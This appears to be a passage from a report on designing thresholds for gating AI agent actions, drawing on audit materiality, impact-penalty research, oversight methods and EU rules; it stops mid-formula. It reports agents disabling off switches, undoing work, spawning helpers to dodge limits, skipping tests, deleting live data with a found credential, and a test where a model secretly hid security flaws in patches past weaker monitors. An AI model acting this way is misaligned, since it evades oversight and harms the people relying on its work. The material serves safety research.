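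The standards require auditors to set a working amount below overall materiality, and to revise overall materiality if they learn something that would have changed it. Auditors must document both amounts, along with the lower level they must set for particular items where smaller errors could influence readers, which might include directors' pay. For the same reason, an agent's payments to the company's own employees could have a lower threshold. The IAASB, the international board that writes the standards, plans to begin revising ISA 320 in 2027 and finish in 2029 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026), so these requirements may change.

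### How managers and auditors judge materiality in practice

In their manuals, six of the eight largest audit firms expect, suggest or require auditors to base overall materiality on 5% of pre-tax income. Acito and colleagues found much more flexibility in what managers wrote to the SEC. They studied 108 exchanges in which the SEC asked a company why it considered an error immaterial, all about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In the 76 exchanges that reported the error as a share of earnings, the largest effect on earnings was at least 23.7% in half and at least 7.9% in three-quarters.

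The sample can't show how often managers excuse errors above 5%, because it contains only errors that companies had already called immaterial. It also overrepresents large errors, because the SEC was more likely to ask about them. The SEC requested explanations for only about 4% of the immaterial errors in the researchers' database. Across that database, the effect exceeded 5% of earnings in 12.6% of cases where companies corrected the current year's accounts, and in 25.9% of the earlier years that they revised. Acito and colleagues think auditors may be more lenient about past years.

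Part of the explanation is that earnings are an unstable benchmark. When a company barely breaks even, a minor error can be a huge share of its profit. Unusually low or near-zero earnings accounted for about half of the periods above 5% that the researchers examined closely. Managers made this argument about 69 periods, but in 17% to 26% of them, depending on the comparison, the figure they called unusually low wasn't low by the company's own standards. The SEC never challenged this argument, though it questioned 17 of the 108 explanations, openly disagreed with seven, and ultimately refused to accept three.

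A 5% threshold can be a large or small amount, depending on what it is a percentage of. For the median company in the sample, 5% of earnings was $3 million, while 5% of assets was $84 million. Similarly, an agent that deletes 200 files may have removed 0.01% of a company's files but everything one employee has written.

The SEC's staff introduced the qualitative factors to explain why a small error could be material. Managers also used qualitative arguments to explain why a large error was immaterial, and the SEC usually accepted them. Some of these arguments were sound, but the same flexibility is risky in a gate. Auto mode's classifier made a similar mistake when it treated a vague request as consent. A gate is safer if context can make a small action more serious, but can make a large action less serious only with specific confirmation from a person.

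*Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) analyzed the actual materiality amounts that the eight largest audit firms had submitted to the PCAOB for inspection. The amounts were related to several measures of a company's size, rather than simply following rules of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax income. According to CII, an investors' association that interviewed Choudhary, companies with higher thresholds had less reliable accounts. This is consistent with higher thresholds letting more errors through, though these companies may also differ in other ways.

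Auditors are flexible about the percentage, but they may still give too little weight to the nature of an error. Regulators have worried that auditors and their clients fixate on amounts and overlook qualitative factors, a concern that Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper took up in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*.

### Where the analogy with agents fails

Much of the accounting method works for agents because it doesn't depend on the errors being in a set of accounts. A company can use an amount as a first filter, judge errors individually and together, keep a margin for errors it hasn't found, and record its thresholds with the reasons for them. The definition of materiality is harder to transfer because it assumes that somebody is judging a known error, usually in money, for the benefit of investors.

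An auditor judges an error after it has happened and can usually measure or estimate it. The company can often still correct the accounts before anyone relies on them, so an audit is more like reviewing an agent's staged changes than gating its actions on a live system. A gating decision comes before the action, when only the possible loss and a rough probability are available. If a $60,000 payment has a 0.1% chance of going to the wrong account, the expected loss is $60. A $60,000 threshold for expected losses would almost never stop anything, while the same threshold for possible losses would stop every payment of that size, however routine. The company in the example used possible losses to gate single payments and actual losses for the monthly total, which is reasonable as long as large payments are rare.

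Auditors also have time to investigate. The FASB held in 1980 that only people with all the facts could properly judge materiality, and that no general standard could replace experienced human judgment. But a gate may have only a few seconds and the text of a command. The qualitative factors are therefore most useful when somebody has turned them into facts software can look up, such as whether the law requires the company to keep a file or whether a contract restricts where a client's data may go.

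Money is a poor measure of some harms. Auditors have a milder version of this problem with errors in the written notes to the accounts, which they can't add up like amounts, though ISA 450 still requires them to consider these errors together with the rest. If a company sets a budget for losses caused by an agent, it may start to treat the unused part as permission for other harms. A company that has lost only $10,000 of a $100,000 monthly budget still shouldn't let the agent leak a patient's file. Actions like that need a separate gate, however much of the budget is left.

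Materiality also leaves out many of the people whom an agent can harm. It depends on what would influence the readers of accounts as a group, and under ISA 320 auditors don't consider the possible effect on specific individuals, whose needs may vary widely. The drivers who arrived at rental counters after the PocketOS deletion weren't reading any accounts, and most people in their position would never see a log of what the agent did. A $300 booking is far below the trivial level in the example, but losing it may leave the customer stranded without a car. The test for a gate needs to be whether a reasonable person who would bear the loss would want somebody to check first. Deleting that booking might then need approval, while a $4,000 overpayment that the company can recover from a regular supplier might need only a record.

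## Measuring how much an action changes what remains possible

Asking whether an affected person would want a check works only if somebody has thought of that person and that loss. AI safety researchers have tried to score actions by how much they change what is still possible afterward, which doesn't require a list of possible harms. Breaking a vase would count against an agent even if nobody had mentioned vases. Much of this work predates agents built on language models, and its best-known formulas are exact only in tiny simulated worlds. It is still useful here because it examines closely what an action should be compared with, which matters for gates too.

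### Reward minus a penalty

The research comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is a complete description of the program's surroundings at one moment, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The designer writes a reward function that awards points for certain states or actions. If it awards points for crossing a room quickly and none for leaving a vase intact, the highest-scoring policy may be to break the vase by walking through it.

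Designers can't list everything an agent must not break, except in very narrow settings. Impact regularization subtracts a general penalty instead:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is the state the designer compares the result to. The deviation measures how far the result differs from the baseline, and λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted for each unit of deviation.

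Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they penalize irreversible actions instead of forbidding them. An agent that can walk around a vase saves only a little time by breaking it, so a modest penalty changes its route. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, which a flat ban would prevent, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh a penalty. The method assumes that the effects the user wanted earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty, because the formula doesn't identify which effects those are.

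### What to compare the action with

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal. When the agent was penalized for departures from the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change. Researchers call this failure interference. Without the penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone. A software agent penalized for any change to a shared folder since its task began would have a similar reason to reverse its colleagues' edits.

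The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The customer would eat the sushi then too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

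The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline prevented both interference and offsetting with every measure that Krakovna and colleagues tried.

Unfortunately, it also removes the incentive to clean up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, and it gets no credit for closing the door afterward. A coding agent that opens a network port for a test and should close it afterward would face the same incentives.

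One proposed fix is to return to the inaction baseline, which allows all undoing, and to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a large enough reward could also outweigh the penalty for real side effects, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent rewarded for every step after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal map of the task, so that the agent may undo the steps it took to reach the goal but not the consequences of reaching it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, see some promise in a compromise that resets the baseline at the start of each plan. The agent could then undo its temporary changes but would have no reason to reverse old ones that people now rely on.

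Doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so a measure that compares each action with doing nothing won't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an agent stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave half the records in each place. The fix is to compare actions with a safe default instead, such as staying in the lane, but an expert may have to design one for each kind of task.

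### Two measures of deviation

A simple measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, but this gives every irreversible action the maximum score, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in an environment where the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to one side or into a corner, where it would stay stuck. Both moves were irreversible in the strict sense, so they received the same penalty, and the agent took the shorter route, which left the box in the corner.

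Relative reachability looks at all the states the agent could have reached and averages the losses. In its simplest form, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't:

deviation = (1 / number of states) × the sum, over every state s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

A variant gives partial credit for states that take longer to reach. Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases, which have four possible states between them. Here the agent breaks vase 1 when it could have done nothing:

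| State | Reachable after doing nothing | Reachable after breaking vase 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both vases would leave only the last state reachable, for a deviation of 0.75.

The score rises with the damage, but far from proportionally. With a hundred vases, breaking the first removes half of all states, and breaking ten removes 99.9% of them. Under the stepwise baseline, the tenth vase alone adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage receives almost no penalty for doing more. The formula also treats a vase and a priceless painting alike if each can only be intact or broken. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

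Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals besides its task. For each goal, an action has a Q-value, which is the total reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took the action now and did its best afterward. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing:

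penalty = the sum, over every extra goal i, of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

The agent then maximizes task reward − λ × penalty / scale. The scale is usually the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, so the penalty becomes a share of what the agent could already achieve.

The extra goals don't need to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behavior. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. For example, damaging a machine makes it harder to produce anything the machine could have made.

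The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch loses nothing and can do more than before, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't discourage it. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues using the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. But counting gains can also discourage useful improvements.

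### From a score to a threshold

With either measure, an action is worthwhile for the agent only if the extra task reward is greater than λ × deviation, so the limit on deviation is the reward divided by λ. If λ is 2 and the reward is 1, the limit is 0.5, which equals the deviation from breaking the first vase. Doubling the reward doubles the limit. This is a serious weakness in a safety threshold because the agent will accept almost any damage if the task reward is large enough.

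Choosing λ is difficult. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the run, which left the agent unable to pursue anything else, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was too low, the side effects came back. The usual advice is to start high and lower λ until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel warn that the range that is both safe and useful may be narrow or unstable, and that people may not notice they have left it if the harm takes a long time to appear. Lindner and colleagues add that lowering λ in fixed steps can skip that range.

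Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proposed an impact budget based on a reference action. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip on command, and the penalty for using it becomes the unit of impact. The agent is allowed N units. Task reward can't exceed 1 and using the whole budget subtracts 1 from the score, so a plan that goes over budget always scores worse than doing nothing.

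Turner's worked example has four goals: a patch of floor is painted, it is unpainted, the agent is in a closet, or it is outside. Knocking over a paint bucket, which paints the floor, makes one goal unattainable, for a penalty of 1/4. Entering the closet through a one-way door makes two unattainable, since the agent can no longer stay outside or paint the floor, for a penalty of 1/2. With a unit of 0.5 and a budget of one unit, painting uses half the budget and entering the closet uses all of it. If the agent's task is to paint the floor, painting scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and entering the closet scores −1.

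To keep the unit small, Turner suggested setting it to the lowest nonzero penalty among about 50 similar actions. Any action that the agent expects to raise the unit gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the reward from any task. The operators start with a small N, raise it slowly and stop as soon as the agent is useful. Turner conceded that nobody knows what the next increase in N will allow until they try it, and that impatient people could abuse the scheme by raising N too far. A commenter doubted that such an agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 would satisfy nearly all of Turner's requirements for an impact measure.

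Even so, a reference action is easier to discuss than λ. People can judge whether an agent should be allowed the equivalent of deleting 20 temporary files, but few would have an opinion on whether λ should be 0.5 or 0.7. The comparison still requires a measure that sensibly ranks other actions against deleting a file.

### Late effects, step sizes and other failures

Comparing an action with one step of doing nothing can miss later harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at the next step either way. By the time it falls, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase.

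Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only extra goal is to stay on. If the agent does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so doing nothing has almost as high a Q-value as disabling the switch at once. With their usual settings, the penalty for disabling it immediately is 1 point. It would be 250 points if the formula compared disabling the switch with actually being off.

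The fix is to simulate several steps of inaction after each option and compare the two end states. The agent is still on in one and off in the other. A version of AUP without these simulations failed the off-switch test. Lindner and colleagues object that the simulated agent does nothing after its action, so a robot that jumps can't plan its landing. Similarly, an agent that stops a web service to restart it would be penalized as if the outage were permanent. They recommend simulating what the agent would do next, though that requires a good prediction of its behavior.

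The penalty can also depend on what counts as one action. AUP penalizes each action separately, so that a later action can't cancel an earlier penalty. In Turner's example of a plan to open a door, cross a room and sit down, AUP compares each of the three actions with doing nothing. *Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges that dividing the same behavior more finely can only raise the total penalty. Suppose unlocking a folder and locking it again each incur a penalty of 0.2. As two actions, they incur a total of 0.4, but as one script they incur no penalty, because the folder ends up as it began.

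This matters for software agents, whose tool calls range from one short command to a script of several hundred lines. A penalty per call would reward an agent for packing its work into long scripts, which are harder to check. Turner later reported a tentative reformulation that seemed to give the same total however the steps were divided. A simpler remedy is for the gate to score each call and also the net change at fixed points, such as the end of each task.

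Some failures come from measuring the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. The agent running it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of λ fixes that. Someone has to specify which waste is toxic, and that brings back part of the list that impact regularization was supposed to replace.

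Tiny actions can also have huge but irrelevant effects, for instance on the weather months later. An agent that predicted these effects well would judge every action too consequential to take. Lindner and colleagues favor comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, rather than comparing two exact futures, but they knew of no working version of this method.

An agent can also get around a limit on its own abilities by creating another agent. Naiff and Goel explain that measures such as AUP track what the original agent can do, so they may miss a much more capable helper. Measures of the world, such as air pressure in a given city or the closing price of a stock exchange, would still reflect the helper's effects. In practice, a gate can treat launching a helper as an action to check, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

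### What is computable for a language-model agent

Relative reachability needs a list of all states and a way to tell which can be reached from which. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure isn't practical beyond grid worlds. A folder of 300 files, each either present or deleted, already has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, even ignoring the files' contents. AUP needs fewer comparisons, but it still requires calculating the best possible future for each goal after each action, which nobody can do for an agent with a shell and an internet connection.

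*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to the more realistic case of agents that can't observe the whole state, by comparing what the agent believes it could achieve before and after an action. It also ranks low impact above the task, so task reward can't compensate for an irreversible change. This ranking corrects a weakness of the λ formula, but the support for the method is mathematical, and designers still have to supply the goals and a model that predicts the results of actions.

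Systems for language-model agents use simpler methods than the formulas. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a person write down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before a call runs, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it. An exact reversal scores up to 1, a partial remedy such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

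On a benchmark of simulated customer service, POLAR raised the average task reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models on airline tasks. But it helped in only eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. On retail tasks, the reward for one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so these results are better evidence of how much the gate hurts task performance than of how much harm it prevents. The score is also 0 for both one irreversible cancellation and a hundred, which is the flaw that relative reachability was meant to fix.

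Other researchers use labels or counts. Waghmare and Sufi label how reversible each tool is instead of calculating it, and *Revisable by Design* calculates a reversibility ratio for a whole task from its tools before the task begins. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts the changes an agent makes outside an explicit list of authorized ones, even when it completes its task. For a gate, this list is a better baseline than doing nothing because requested changes don't count as damage, but someone has to write it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses records of an agent's runs to estimate how much control it has over its surroundings, without needing a list of goals. Because this estimate describes the agent and not a single action, it could help decide how strict a gate should be but not which call to stop.

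*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes Calibrated Collective Oversight, the working method most similar to AUP. It replaces Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. For each possible action, it adds up how far each overseer's score for that action is from its score for a safe fallback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × that total.

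The method also sets λ automatically. The operator chooses a target rate of harm, α, and λ changes after every decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is 1 if the chosen action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and an η of 0.3, a harmful choice raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless choices cancel one harmful choice, so the rate settles near one in 20.

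Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions the average harm is at most:

α + ((λ_safe − λ_start) / η + 1) / T

Here λ_safe is high enough that the agent always chooses the fallback. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It requires that the fallback never does harm, that every other action gets some penalty, and that the operator learns whether each choice was harmful. Further results allow for delayed or noisy reports of harm.

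In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, one each with a small, medium and large allowance of work. About half the time, it had a secret instruction to hide a security flaw in the patch with the largest allowance. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing it and four random files from the project. The fallback was the patch with the smallest allowance. The last column is our own calculation of how many issues would be solved by choosing randomly between the patches with the smallest and largest allowances, while accepting the same share of flawed patches.

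| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm followed the target closely, as expected from the proof. But the method solved only about one to four more issues out of 300 than the random mix would have. Meeting the target is poor evidence that the overseers could tell a flawed patch from a sound one, because adjusting λ works even with bad overseers, by pushing the agent toward the fallback more often. The test was hard because the flaws were meant to look like ordinary design choices.

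Results were better in a text adventure game whose actions are labeled for ethical violations such as stealing. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about the same as it did without the penalty.

A gate could use this method for frequent, minor and quickly discovered mistakes, such as edits that a programmer has to revert. It can't protect a live database, because λ rises only after harm has happened. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend using it alongside checks on single actions.

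The PocketOS deletion shows how much of the older theory a gate can use. Counting gains in ability as impact is a good reason to check an agent when it picks up a new credential. The exact AUP formula would probably have missed the credential pickup, because an agent that did nothing could have opened the same file a step later, so its Q-values would hardly have differed. The deletion would have scored high only if the model behind the score represented the volume as holding live data. Naiff and Goel point out that these measures rely on the agent's own picture of the world. That picture was wrong here, so a gate would have needed to get information about the volume's contents from the hosting company.

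## How many small actions add up to a large effect

A gate that checks actions one at a time can allow a large loss, even with perfect information about every action. Suppose a company lets its support agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. The agent misreads the returns policy and sends $50 each to 1,000 customers who weren't entitled to it. The company loses $50,000 without any of the refunds requiring approval.

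If each of N ungated actions can cost up to τ (tau), the total can reach N × τ. People usually set τ at the amount they could afford to lose in one mistake, which puts no limit on N. A clerk who handles 20 refunds a day would need 50 working days to issue 1,000 of them, long enough for a colleague to notice. An agent that issues one every ten seconds would finish in under three hours. Lowering τ is a poor remedy, because keeping 1,000 refunds within a total of $500 would require a τ of 50 cents, and nearly every refund would then need approval.

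The bound also applies to expected losses, but an average doesn't show whether losses come separately or all at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 refunds has a 1% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of $500. If the mistakes are independent, the company will almost never lose more than $1,000. If they all come from one misreading of the policy, the company has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $50,000. An agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so the second case is more realistic. Auditors set performance materiality below their overall limit partly because small errors add up, but that margin only works if someone keeps a total of the errors.

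### Sums, combinations and drift

Refunds are the simplest case because their losses add up. The bound of N × τ fails when actions are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder that only staff can open. A week later, it makes the folder public so that an outside designer can download a logo. Neither action would do any harm without the other, so a running total of their separate harms would stay at zero even though the customer list leaked. To catch this, a gate has to judge the second action in light of what the first one changed.

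*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a gate that scores both the immediate danger of an action and the risk that has built up over the run. To produce these scores, a model condenses the agent's history and proposed action into a compact internal state and predicts the state that would follow. The gate can then pass the action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or the risk comes from accumulation.

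The third pattern is drift, in which people's idea of normal shifts with the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent changes ten files a week outside its project, and the gate raises an alarm if a week's count is more than 20% above the previous week's. If the count rises by 10% a week, it will reach 67 after 20 weeks without an alarm. If the gate instead applied the 20% limit to the original count of ten, it would raise an alarm after two weeks.

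An agent's own work can also cause drift. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, explains that an early mistake changes the situation in which the agent makes its next decisions, and that later decisions then rely on flawed notes or plans. An agent that skips a failing test and writes "test not needed" in its notes may skip that test every time afterward. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to people who use AI, whose experiences shape their later choices, but its scenario illustrates such drift and does not show that it is common.

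### Measurements from long agent runs

Researchers have begun to test whether agents become less safe as runs get longer. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) used an automated attacker that adapts to an agent's replies, and tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten. In scenarios about instability over long runs, the share that ended unsafely rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Across 14 other types of risk, it rose only from 30.9% to 35.5%, and for some of those types it changed little or inconsistently.

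Short tests therefore miss some failures, but the risk did not grow in proportion to the number of turns. If every turn had carried the same independent risk, 62.9% after four turns would have risen to about 92% after ten, and 30.9% to about 60%. Agents probably fail early in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The longer runs also gave the attacker more attempts, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that drift without being attacked.

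*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied agents that keep a memory across many unrelated, harmless tasks, with no attacker involved. One was an email agent tested on messages from the energy company Enron. The agent's violations accumulated over the run, but so did those of a version without memory. A cumulative count can't fall, so its rise alone isn't evidence of drift. The tasks also changed during the run, and the paper warns that this makes the effect of memory hard to isolate. The total still matters to the company that bears the damage, whether or not memory caused it.

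A rare failure can also become likely through repetition alone. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) built 120 scripted episodes to test risks that agents carry from one session to the next, such as leaking one user's data to another or gradually losing track of a constraint. They warn that a model with an average accuracy of 78% may still leak data in 4% of episodes. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 50 independent episodes is 87%.

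### Can an action too small to notice matter?

A threshold for single actions is harder to defend if effects that nobody could notice still count, and the philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that they do. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. If imperceptible effects couldn't make an act wrong, none of the torturers would have acted wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd.

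In this case one can still blame each torturer for the total effect of a thousand turns. Parfit then changes the case so that each torturer presses a button once, which turns the switch by one step for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly. One explanation is that each inflicts a tiny, unnoticeable harm on each of a thousand people, and these harms add up to a large one. Parfit believes that such harms exist but prefers a less controversial explanation, that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that together causes severe pain.

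Julia Nefsky questions the appeal to the group in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. She asks why an act should count as part of the set that does the harm if the harm would have been the same without it. A torturer could accept that the group did something terrible and still deny having contributed.

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that single acts do make a difference, or at least might. His main example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken.

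This reasoning applies to many software failures. Suppose a shared disk fails when full, at a cost of $10,000, and each of an agent's files takes up a thousandth of it. If nobody knows how full the disk is, each file has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the failure, for an expected loss of $10. Kagan adds that the argument changes if the customer knows the count, because someone who knew that exactly 66 other chickens would be sold that day could buy the 67th without causing a new order. Similarly, a gate that checks the free space can safely allow most files and block the one that would fill the disk.

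The torturers are a harder case, because no single press seems to trigger anything. Kagan argues that it is impossible for every press to make no perceptible difference. A victim asked "are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000 would say no at 0 and yes at 1,000. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, the answer could never change, so at least one step must make a perceptible difference. Critics have objected that this argument relies too much on how people report their experiences, or on disputed ideas about vague words such as "pain".

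*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) avoids both objections by using lotteries. One lottery picks a setting at random from 0 to 999, and the other picks from 1 to 1,000, which is the same as raising every setting in the first by one step. If no single step ever made the victim worse off, and it were permissible to do anything guaranteed to make nobody worse off, it would be permissible to swap the first lottery for the second. But the lotteries share the settings from 1 to 999, so the swap only replaces a chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of the worst setting, which is plainly bad for the victim. The torturer's excuse depends on both assumptions, and at least one of them must be false.

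Philosophers still disagree about why each act is wrong. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, accepts that Kagan's argument has serious shortcomings but holds that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case. Designers of a gate don't have to settle this, because under all of these explanations, the fact that nobody would notice an action doesn't mean it can be ignored. Most losses from agents are also easier to add up than pain, since a $50 refund costs $50 whether or not anyone notices it.

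### This year's error and the balance

Accountants have had to decide whether to judge a repeated error by the amount it adds each year or by the accumulated total. In the main example in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), a company overstates a liability by another $20 each year and treats each $20 as immaterial. By the fifth year, the liability is $100 too high.

Companies were using two methods to measure such an error. The rollover approach counts the error in this year's income. The iron curtain approach counts the error in the year-end balance, whenever it arose. The table shows what each method would report in year five, depending on whether the company leaves the error in place or removes it.

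| What the company does in year five | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the error and adds another $20 | $20 | $100 |
| Removes the whole error | $80 | $0 |

Suppose any error above $50 is material. Under the rollover approach, the balance could grow by $20 a year indefinitely. The SEC's staff knew of companies where the balance had grown so large that removing it would have materially distorted that year's income, and some proposed to leave it permanently. The iron curtain approach accounts for the growing balance but not for the effect of the correction on the current year's income. When the company removes the $100, only $20 of it belongs to year five, so that year's expenses are $80 too low. The staff's solution was to measure the error both ways and adjust the accounts if either figure is material. If the correction would distort the current year, the company should correct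 the earlier years' accounts instead.

A coding agent that leaves 20 unused access keys behind every month creates the same problem. Each month looks ordinary, but after five months there are 100 live keys that somebody could steal. Counting live keys at the end of each month would reveal the buildup, but not that the agent had deleted all 100 in one afternoon, including a few that other programs had started to use. A gate needs to check both how many keys exist and how many changed during the month, and should treat a large cleanup as a consequential action in itself.

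### Rules that combine limits

European payment law limits both the single payment and the running total. Banks must normally use strong customer authentication, which requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets them skip it for small payments under these limits:

| Type of payment | Single payment | Total since the last authentication | Number since the last authentication |
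|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop (Article 11) | €50 | €150 | 5 |
| Remote, such as online (Article 16) | €30 | €100 | 5 |

Every payment must be within the limit for a single payment and within either the limit on the total amount or the limit on the number of payments. Amendments in 2022 and 2023 left both articles unchanged.

The two running limits require authentication at different points. After four online payments of €30, the total is €120, so a bank that limits the total must authenticate the fifth payment, while a bank that limits the number of payments need not. After ten payments of €1, only the bank that limits the number must authenticate the next one. Article 16 counts only previous payments toward the total, so by its wording a thief with a stolen card could spend €100 and then another €30 before the bank had to check. Without a running limit, 1,000 payments of €30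 could go through unauthenticated, for a total of €30,000.

Rules on reporting cyber incidents combine small events in a similar way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which supplements DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, several minor incidents count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- They occurred at least twice within six months.
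- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Financial firms, except the smallest, have to check every month for repeated minor incidents. The reason given is that these can be a sign of serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

*Recurring incidents* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets a similar rule for some digital companies covered by NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. The incidents must together meet a financial loss test, which *Significant incidents* (2024), also published there, sets at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €20 million that loses €300,000 in each of two outages four months apart would have to report them if they had the same cause, but this test would not require a report if the causes were different.

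The SEC's rule on disclosing cyber incidents is looser. The SEC had proposed that companies report a series of individually immaterial incidents when they became material in total. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*, the SEC dropped that requirement but extended the definition of an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". This wording has no six-month period and doesn't require a common cause, so it can cover more cases, but companies have to judge which occurrences are related.

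### A budget that each action draws down

The most direct way to limit the N × τ total is a budget B that every action draws on. Before each refund, the gate adds the refund amount to what the agent has spent since the last approval. If the sum would exceed B, the agent has to wait for approval. The total between two approvals therefore can't exceed B, however many refunds the agent issues.

Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them, is the best worked-out example of such a budget. Each published answer contains some random noise. An answer has a privacy cost of ε (epsilon) if, for any person and any possible result:

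probability of the result with that person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

The inequality must also hold with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely, so someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether that person is in the dataset.

The basic composition theorem states that the costs add up. If k answers cost ε₁, ε₂, … εₖ, publishing all of them costs at most:

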